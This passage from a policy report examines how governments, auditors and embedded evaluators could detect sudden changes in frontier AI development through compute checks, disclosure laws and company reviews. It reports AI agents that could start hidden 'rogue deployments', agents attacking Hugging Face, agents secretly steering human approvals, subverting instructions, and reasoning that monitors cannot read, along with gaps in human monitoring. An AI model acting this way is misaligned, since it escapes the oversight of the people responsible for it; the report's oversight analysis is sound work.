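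A change could also go unreported under the AI Act. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must notify the Commission when it learns that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and the guidelines set no second trigger at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. A company could therefore train one base model, notify the Commission, and spend the next year improving the model with reinforcement learning and selling several products based on it. A company that builds on another developer's model usually has no provider duties unless it adds more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A small team with a powerful new way of refining models could stay below that limit for a long time.

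Distillation hides the most compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10²⁷ FLOP, keeps it in-house, and sells a student model that took 10²⁶. The company has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's text for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total would look low for its abilities, and an outsider who didn't know about the teacher might mistake this for a breakthrough in efficiency.

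### Checking the figures

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a developer and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would need a reason to doubt a reported total before using those powers against a false one. It could look for that reason in three places: the companies that rent out the chips, the records of the chips, and the training run.

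A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute without inspecting the customer's work. This takes little effort and reveals few secrets, but no single provider sees everything that Anthropic runs, and Google trains its models on its own chips. The American proposal would have helped because it covered clusters as well as training runs, so the department could have compared the training that companies reported with what their machines could do.

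The comparison is imprecise. For example, 300,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, might run for 90 days. If an inspector knows only that they achieved between 35% and 45% of their peak, the total lies between 8.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The difference is almost twice the compute of either training run in the example at the start of this section. Counters inside the chips could narrow the range by logging how much work each chip did, but the inspector would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the counters or left chips off the list.

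To confirm that a declared run took place as described, an inspector could repeat parts of it. The developer would save a checkpoint at regular intervals, together with the exact data it used in between. The inspector would pick a few intervals at random, start from the earlier checkpoint, train on the same data, and see whether the result matched the later one. If the developer had made up a share *q* of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one in *n* tries would be

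1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the intervals were false, rerunning 22 at random would give a 90% chance of catching at least one. For a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 1,000 intervals, the 22 reruns would take about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 hours on 100,000 of the chips above. The results would never match exactly, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them differently, so the inspector and the developer would need to agree on a tolerance. The inspector would also see the data and the design, and would probably have to work on the developer's machines.

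Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model chooses its words partly at random, so a second attempt would differ from the first. The developer could save the original attempts. The inspector would then check how likely the saved checkpoint was to write them, which takes only 2 operations per weight per token, and repeat the learning step as before. Even if every interval matched, the inspector would know only that the declared run was real. A company that wanted to hide case A would not declare it, so the inspector would have no checkpoints to work from. To detect it, the inspector would have to go back to the chip records and find out what the remaining chips were doing.

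Power use and network traffic can partly reveal what a developer's chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data after every batch, so their power draw and traffic follow a regular rhythm. When a company serves customers, small groups of chips work independently, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A developer could blur the difference, for instance by adding useless traffic, but that would waste expensive chips. An inspector could therefore probably recognise a large pretraining run without reading any code.

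The activities that matter in case B look much more alike. Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning, write synthetic data or run research agents all produce text with a finished or half-finished model. Reinforcement learning can sometimes be identified because the system has to send updated weights to all the groups of chips every so often. Research agents start experiments, but people do too, so the experiments alone don't show that agents are running. To find out whether a block of chips was being used to write practice problems or design the next training method, an inspector would have to read the job logs and some of the text, which would reveal much more about the company than its compute use.

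## What do disclosure laws require, and what would they show?

A government can require a company to report on its work in writing instead of inspecting its chips. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that do this. EU and California officials are therefore entitled to information about frontier models that academics never see. But most of the duties start only when a company releases a model, and most of the reports cover danger rather than pace or design.

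### The law in December 2026

| Law and duty | Who reports | What they report | To whom and when | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Suppliers of general-purpose models | Architecture, number of weights, training methods, compute | The Commission's AI Office, when it asks | No |
| EU AI Act: data summary | The same companies | Broad types and sources of training data | Everyone, when the model goes on the market | Yes |
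| EU Code of Practice: model report | Companies that signed the Code, for their most capable models | Risk assessments, an outline of design and training, use of the model to develop other models | The AI Office, by release and then at least every six months | At most a summary |
| California's SB 53: safety framework | Large developers | How they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | Everyone, with a yearly review | Yes, with redactions |
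| SB 53: transparency report | All frontier developers | Intended uses of a new model; large developers add risk summaries | Everyone, at release | Yes |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Large developers | Their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | No |
| SB 53: incident report | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The same office within 15 days, or law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger is imminent | No |
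| New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Large developers | Safety framework, reports on new models, incidents | The public and the state; incidents within 72 hours | Partly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | – | Broadly similar to SB 53 | – | – |

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's rules for the most capable models, and other companies must show this another way. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Charnock and colleagues count the RAISE Act among the laws that require regular private reports. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the laws of Illinois and New York similar to California's.

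Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, but it is not yet law. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In mid-September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of AI legislation was not yet clear. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it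 again.

A federal law could leave officials with less information than they have now. Saxena reports, citing a sponsor's office, that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which required large developers to publish their risk assessments before releasing a model. If Congress replaced California's quarterly summaries with such assessments, no American official would regularly hear about models that companies kept for internal use. The draft partly made up for this by giving auditors access to company records every six months.

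### Release or use, risk or training

Whether a reporting duty could reveal a discontinuity depends on what event triggers a report and what the company must cover in it.

| | Report on risk | Report on training |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by release | California's transparency report, Europe's model report | Europe's data summary and technical documentation, parts of the model report |
| Triggered by internal use | California's quarterly summary | None |

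No law covers the bottom right cell of the table, where a discontinuity would probably appear first. The European notice of a large training run comes even earlier, but it contains little more than the run's total compute.

Outsiders can learn little about a company's training from a report on its risks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk roughly as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a company's agents have doubled the speed of its research, but its staff sincerely believe that the agents are well supervised and can't help anyone build a weapon, the company can truthfully report that the risk from internal use is low. Anthropic did something similar in public in August, when it described a speed-up of 1.97 times as "not yet" a factor of 2.

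Incident reports are triggered by harm, so they are even less likely to reveal a change of pace. CalMatters notes that California's law covers only incidents involving death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". On that description, OpenAI would probably not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, although the attack was better evidence of what its unreleased systems could do than most system cards are.

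### Does European law cover models that nobody sells?

The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. The Commission's guidelines treat some models as on the market even though only their developer uses them, but the Act does not make clear which models this covers. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

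His main argument for coverage depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act covers a company that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". Staff seldom work with a bare model. They usually use a system, such as a coding agent that can read the company's files and start experiments. According to Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover case A's model, which the company keeps for itself, from the day staff in a Dublin office started using an agent built on it.

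Lawyers could also use the same provisions to argue for a narrower reading. Article 2 covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market, and legislators may have intended the difference. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping" before it reaches the market, which describes case A's model well. Recital 97 also exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these aren't essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo replies that it would be odd for the Act to cover a company's in-house use of a narrow, fairly weak system but not its in-house use of a powerful general-purpose model, as this reading implies.

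Another exemption covers systems and models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. If AI research counted as scientific research, this could exempt the models that matter in cases A and B. Pistillo argues that most AI research doesn't count, because the Act treats product-oriented research differently. He draws the boundary by analogy with European chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product-oriented. Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would then count as scientific research, while using agents to improve the next commercial model would be product-oriented.

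Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the Large Hadron Collider is science on a huge scale. He also notes that European data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific.

The case for coverage is weakest in its reliance on Recital 97. European courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, a principle Pistillo himself applies to a different recital. A court could therefore follow Article 3(63) instead. The broad reading fits the Act's purpose better, but it is more persuasive for a model that helps build the next product than for one that only does research.

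A company could also weaken the argument by giving the agent only to staff outside the EU. The Act might still apply if the company sent the agent's research results to colleagues in Europe, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use there.

Both readings exclude the training run itself, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes into service. The dispute also matters only if the Commission knows about the model, and a company that privately decides its model is exempt has no duty to disclose that decision.

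### The three cases under current law

In case A, where staff start using the model in January, California's Office of Emergency Services could receive a summary by April. This is the only American disclosure duty that would clearly apply. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what a company has to disclose about its internal models. A paragraph saying that the company has assessed internal use and found the risk acceptable might be enough, even if it doesn't mention that the model is a year and a half ahead of the trend. The AI Office should receive a full model report in January if European staff use the model and the broad reading of the AI Act is right. Under the narrow reading, it may have to wait until the model is released.

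Quarterly summaries might give the state little advance notice of a new model, judging by Mythos Preview. A summary for the first quarter of 2026 would have covered the model's first five weeks of wide internal use, but it would have reached the state at about the time of the public announcement on 7 April.

The European Code covers Case B, where the pace doubles, better than any American law does. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In a model report, a company has to describe how it has used the model to develop other models, and which techniques, including other AI, it intends to use on the model over the next six months. Because companies update these reports, the AI Office could compare two or three descriptions within a year. But the Code requires only a high-level account, and a statement such as "We use our models throughout our research" could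 be true both before and after the doubling. Officials would have grounds to ask questions within about six months, but they would not have a figure for the speed-up.

Current law is most useful in case C, where the model reasons in numbers, if the model is released. A model report outlines the architecture, and the AI Office can request the technical documentation for details. If OpenAI followed the Code when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, the AI Office received an outline of the design at about that time, while everyone else relied on a leak. An official who understood the issue could then have asked how many layers loop and how often, but the researcher working on monitoring methods would still not have had the answers. If the model in case C were used only internally, officials would be no better informed than in case A.

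### Reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose the most direct remedy for case A. They want companies to report on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of internally deployed models. On capabilities, a company would say how the model is related to its public models, whether it is far ahead of them in any important field, and how it scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research. Their examples are RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. By default, companies would report new scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

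For GPT-4, even the slower 90-day deadline would have fallen around 6 November 2022, more than three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and 128 days before it announced GPT-4. For Mythos Preview, 90 days of internal use ended on 25 May 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. The rule would have required disclosure before the announcement only if Anthropic had treated Mythos as a major update, which it plainly was.

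The same reports would help with case B, though more slowly. If a company's pace doubled from 15 to 30 index points a year, its best internal model would be about 4 points above the old trend at the first quarterly report, 7.5 at the second and 11 at the third. Individual scores are uncertain, so it might take six to nine months to convince readers. METR's report on Anthropic came about 13 months after the pace rose there.

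This assumes the benchmarks can still measure the difference. Charnock and colleagues warn that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro may be close to saturation, so a company would have to add harder tests regularly and run some models on both the old and new tests.

For case C, the useful item is under safety measures, where companies would report how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. If they reported this on the same schedule as the benchmark scores, a sharp fall in monitors' ability to follow the reasoning would appear within three months. Readers would learn that their methods might be failing, but not which design was responsible.

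### Measuring the handover of research

Chan and colleagues want to measure how far AI has taken over research and how this affects human oversight. Besides the figures on spending and compute discussed earlier, their 14 metrics include how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, which permissions AI systems have, and how often AI subverts its instructions. They recommend combining metrics. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, a company might be handing over control too fast.

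These metrics could give an early sign of case B, because they describe the research before it produces a better model. Suppose that in January researchers spend half their week writing code and a tenth of it checking AI's work, and that by June the proportions have reversed. A government that received the figures quarterly would know by July that the job had changed. It would not know whether research had become faster, since checking the code might take as long as writing it once did. The metrics would not reveal a single exceptional model or a new architecture, so they would be little help in detecting cases A and C.

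*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), argued that the usual measures of automation were becoming less informative. Claude already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, so that share cannot rise much further. OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays had nearly doubled since mid-August, to 5.7, but it is an uncertain guide to progress. The report therefore proposed measuring the work that people still do, which is mainly reviewing what agents have done and deciding what to do next.

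To test its review process, a company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a backdoor in the code, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The company would also report how long people take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

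Anthropic's monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, but people read only about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that each needed a human reader, reading them at that rate would take almost two years.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and disclose any occasion when an AI agent made one anyway. Companies would also report how much compute agents can use for experiments without approval. Formal human approval may be a weak check, since in one recent trial, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Companies would therefore also measure how often their staff reject deliberately bad proposals.

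They also want automation levels for each type of task, with a warning when AI leads every task in a line of research. A single average would not show this. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and reports that AI leads 26% of the tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in each line, or it might lead all 20 tasks in two lines and six elsewhere. In the second case, two lines of research already run with people only supervising.

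Apollo's measures could reveal the start of case B sooner than any test score. If the share of experimental compute that agents use at their own discretion rose from 1% to 20%, a quarterly report would show it within three months. Because the measures describe how the company works rather than how good its models are, a reader would still need test scores to confirm that the pace had changed. The measures would miss case A if people had built the exceptional model in the ordinary way, and they do not cover the design in case C.

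### California's next step

The California Government Operations Agency's report of 16 November 2026 recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations would also allow the government to limit the use of AI to design AI. Pistillo and colleagues write that the agency recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's voluntary reporting of its automation levels. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment.

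The testing would give the earliest warning of case A, because outsiders could discover the model's abilities at a checkpoint before staff began to use it. The compute figure could reveal case B within a quarter or two if automation was the cause, but not if the company had found a better method. Testers might notice unreadable reasoning in case C if they had access to the raw traces.

These are only recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor Newsom, who commissioned the report, leaves office in January. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so a discontinuity in 2027 would occur under the existing rules. Two-thirds of the legislature could instead vote to bring the bill into force immediately.

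### Objections to disclosure

Reports take time and money to produce. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that tests such as RE-Bench are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computation, but companies already run these tests for their releases. The duties also fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which four extra sets of scores a year would be a minor expense. A stronger objection is that each state might require a different form. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). A common standard like the one Apollo proposes would answer this objection, as long as Congress didn't set it below California's current requirements.

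Companies can also choose definitions that suit them. SB 53 lets them propose their own reporting schedule, and Charnock and colleagues let them decide which updates are "major". Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's claims about monitoring cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's cover "most" settings. Regulators could set the definitions themselves, and a shared list of research tasks already exists. Anthropic has published automation levels, while OpenAI uses the list to report its agents' success rates. If both companies reported both figures for every category, outsiders could at least compare them. A regulator could also define a major update in advance, for example as a gain of 5 points on an agreed index.

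Confidential reports do not directly help academics, and this is the most serious objection for alignment research. The California Legislature exempted internal-use summaries from the Public Records Act, so researchers can't obtain them on request and may keep studying the wrong kind of model. Still, a company will probably tell a regulator more if its rivals can't read the answer, and officials could act on what they learn without publishing it. Researchers would also need only a small part of the contents. If the AI Office announced that at least one leading developer had moved much of its models' reasoning out of readable text, without naming the company or the method, people studying reasoning traces could change their plans. A regulator would need a rule that required or allowed such announcements, and companies would need to know the rule before they reported.

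Enforcement is weak, particularly in America. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the bill's audit requirement and the attorney general's power to write further rules. The June draft of the federal law was tougher, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

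A company that deceived a regulator would risk lawsuits as well as fines, and would lose credibility with investors. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in the same week that Newsom released the agency's report. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists SB 813 as California law since 9 September. The law creates a framework for independent organisations that could check what companies report.

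Until such checks are routine, employees are the people most likely to expose a false report about an internal model. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, and the agency recommends extending that protection to contractors and former staff. But a researcher who has used the company's best model since January can report that the April summary omits it only if they have seen the summary.

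## Can reviewers be given access without publishing the secrets?

Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly on safety grounds, and someone with no stake in the company's profits could agree with him. If the leading company published a training method that cut its compute needs by two-thirds, a rival could copy it and, by Ho and colleagues' formula, gain about four months of normal progress without doing any research. If the rival already used AI in its research, the better model would also help it build the next one sooner. Companies with weak safeguards would get the method at the same time as everyone else, and the disclosure couldn't be undone.

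Publication would also give the leading company less time to be careful. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work without losing first place, but only two months if publication cuts its lead to two.

Publication can weaken security too. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. Thieves who saw the scores of unreleased models would know whose weights were most worth stealing. Even a figure that reveals no technical details could intensify a race, because rivals might respond to news of a speed-up by moving more of their chips to automated research.

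### What each item would give away

The argument is strongest for the training recipe. A delay makes a recipe less useful to rivals, but also to safety researchers. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. By that estimate, a company using a year-old recipe would need about six times as much compute for the same capability as one using the latest. A researcher given the year-old recipe would be studying methods that the leading companies had largely stopped using.

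A rival told that Anthropic's pace has doubled can infer that automated research may be worth pursuing, but not how to do it. It probably believed this already, since OpenAI publishes figures on its agents' work and, as The Indian Express notes, is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic let METR publish the doubling but redacted most of the explanation, so it seems to make much the same distinction between the growth rate and how it was achieved.

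The race objection still applies to growth rates, because a confirmed doubling might persuade a hesitant board to spend more. But secrecy can also fuel a race if companies that can't see their rivals' progress assume the worst. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in September to improve their models more slowly. Companies could hardly agree on a slower pace, or check that others were keeping to it, without measuring the current pace.

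In the second half of November, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026) called this "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely word fragments. The figures describe the quantity that staff watch during training, but a rival can't use them to work out the data or the design.

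A benchmark score for an unreleased model reveals more. Rivals learn that a certain level of performance is achievable, and customers may put off buying the current product. Yet Anthropic published detailed scores for Mythos Preview months before the public could use a model of that class. A company can round most scores or report only the gap to its best public model. Hacking and biology scores are harder to publish early, because attackers may learn from them what a stolen model could do.

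Some yes-or-no questions about a model's design give away more than others. Suppose ten new designs look equally promising and a rival needs two months to test each one. Testing them in random order, the rival would need 11 months on average to find the one that works, but it would need only two if a reviewer named the right design. If the reviewer said only that the leading company had changed its design, the rival would still have to search, but it would know there was something to find. It would be safer to ask reviewers about the consequence that matters to outsiders, such as whether the model can reason at length without writing anything down. A yes would still narrow the rival's search, but much less than naming the method would.

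### Letting a few people look

McCandlish thinks reviewers can partly make up for what the public doesn't see. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that the more access reviewers have, the clearer the picture they form. Companies and governments have tried or proposed several ways of giving reviewers access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to check AI companies' safety and security claims roughly as accountants check financial statements.

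| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the public may read | Who can stop or cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The company, or a government that asks for access | A nearly finished model, sometimes with raw traces | A summary in the system card, or the tester's own report | Often the company, under a private contract |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, privileged legal material or, by default, architecture | METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can cut narrow categories of information but cannot veto findings |
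| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Models in training, testing and internal use, and approved staff | Reports, with an account of the limits on the work | OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| Audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose | The company, on standard terms | Training processes, division of compute, governance records, staff | A summary or redacted report | The company can correct factual errors but should not influence conclusions |
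| Confidential report to a government | The law names the recipient | What the company writes | Usually nothing | The law and the officials who apply it |
| Delayed publication | Nobody | – | The item itself, after a wait | The company, unless a law sets the date |
| Protected report by staff | Nobody | Whatever the employee's job reveals | Usually nothing at first | Depends on the law and the employee's contract |

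Testing before release is the oldest way to give reviewers access, and testers often get very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the publicly documented periods, though Claude did the research and the compiler, miclchen, only spot-checked it. METR had six days with o1-preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take a long time to develop. The European Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks.

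An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks for a month of government access before a model comes out. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A month would be a large improvement on three days, but if it is counted back from release, it doesn't apply to a model the company never releases.

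Reviewers can also check a company's written claims. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This takes the company little effort, and the reviewer can tell readers whether the hidden passages support the public ones. But the reviewer sees only the evidence that the company thought worth writing about.

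Charnock and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which auditors and regulators would learn a model's lineage at once, for instance whether an internal model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, and the public would learn it after a short delay. Publishing the lineage after a few months would reveal little about a model that was about to be released anyway. There is hardly any reason to delay publishing a growth rate, because rivals can't copy it and it already takes months to measure.

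### How far to trust an audit

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

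Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and let them rely less on the company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. METR's work on Anthropic's pace was deep by current standards, but it was far from level 4 because two Anthropic researchers collected and analysed much of the data.

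The difference matters most for case A, where the company keeps an exceptional model in-house. An auditor who works from the company's own list of models can confirm that every listed model has passed its tests. To rule out an unlisted model, the auditor would have to account for the company's chips, which is also what makes compute reports hard to verify.

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover internal use as well as public products. They would examine four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security and social harms such as addiction. The list doesn't include a change of pace, but auditors could still measure one, because they would see how a company divides its compute and would check whether its claims are true. If Anthropic published a speed-up of 1.7 times, for example, an auditor could test that number, but the auditor might have no claim to test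 if the company published nothing.

They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would help with case B, where the pace doubles, because a finding that "internal models pose little risk" might be valid for a year at the old pace but only six months at the new one.

California has begun to give such auditors a legal role with SB 813, which it enacted in 2026. The law would reduce companies' control over their reviewers if public officials decided which organisations qualified. But a company free to choose among those organisations might still pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants of companies listed in America.

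### One review of four companies

METR tested how much several companies would share for its Frontier Risk Report, which was published on 19 May 2026 and covers February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. Some also told METR about incidents they had not made public. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation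 or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The companies kept considerable control over the evidence. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of METR's posts, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public. METR's main conclusions describe agents at "AI companies" in general, so readers can't tell whether one company was far ahead of the other three. Combining the findings protects each company's secrets, but in case A it would also hide the exceptional model.

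For case C, where a model reasons without readable text, METR received information about the models' architecture and reported that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A researcher working on reasoning traces could conclude that studying them was still a suitable method for frontier models in early 2026. The report did not reveal architectural details, such as the number of layers, to rivals.

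That answer soon went out of date, because in September OpenAI released Astra, which reportedly repeats some of its layers. METR's finding covers the models of February and March, so it doesn't show how much repetition Astra uses. A reviewer could answer the question for Astra with one rounded number, the factor by which the repeated layers multiply the computation for each word fragment. Running half the layers twice gives a factor of 1.5, and so does running a tenth of them six times. If the reviewer said only that the factor was below 2, rivals could not tell these two designs apart, but safety researchers would know that it was not 4.5, the factor for running half the layers eight times.

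If METR published the same reassurance about a company every quarter and then stopped, readers would guess that the answer had changed. A company that expected to change its design might therefore refuse to take part, so it would be easier to get companies to agree before they know whose answer will change first.

METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at release. This is right for cases A and B, because both can happen without a product release. But the public got the results about seven weeks after the period they covered, and a repeat would have to be much faster to warn anyone about a model that staff had just started using.

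### The promises of September

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The same day, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord is much less demanding than the earlier promises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, names no common auditor or single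 method of testing.

It also gives the public little information. In case A, the auditor could confirm that the company had monitored its new model's capabilities properly, and the board committee could read the scores, without anyone outside learning that the model was exceptional.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access.

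The terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic now has three tiers of reviewers. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some things, and reviewers may publicly object to the redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

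SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So only METR comes close to what people usually imagine an "embedded evaluator" to be.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will monitor training runs, among other things. METR also has an agreement, but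 it is narrower than METR had proposed.

Critics replied that this was not the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve each member of a review team and choose which staff the team may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

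Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He finds it plausible that they fulfil the White House Accord, as OpenAI said. Both judgements can be right because the accord, unlike Altman's commitment, never mentioned employee-like access.

### The three cases again

METR's team at Anthropic would have a good chance of reporting case A, because it would probably hear about an exceptional model within weeks and Anthropic could not veto its view of the risk. The company has already let METR publish estimates based on unreleased models. At OpenAI, Apollo's team might meet such a model during training, but Apollo's four questions are about subversion. The team could truthfully report that the model was no more prone to subversion than the last one without mentioning that it was a year and a half ahead of the trend.

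For case B, a short visit is enough only if the company hands over its records, because a doubling of pace takes many months to show in new scores. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration because it saw scores going back years. None of the questions Apollo and Transluce have announced for OpenAI is about pace, so both could finish their work without noticing that OpenAI had doubled its pace during their stay.

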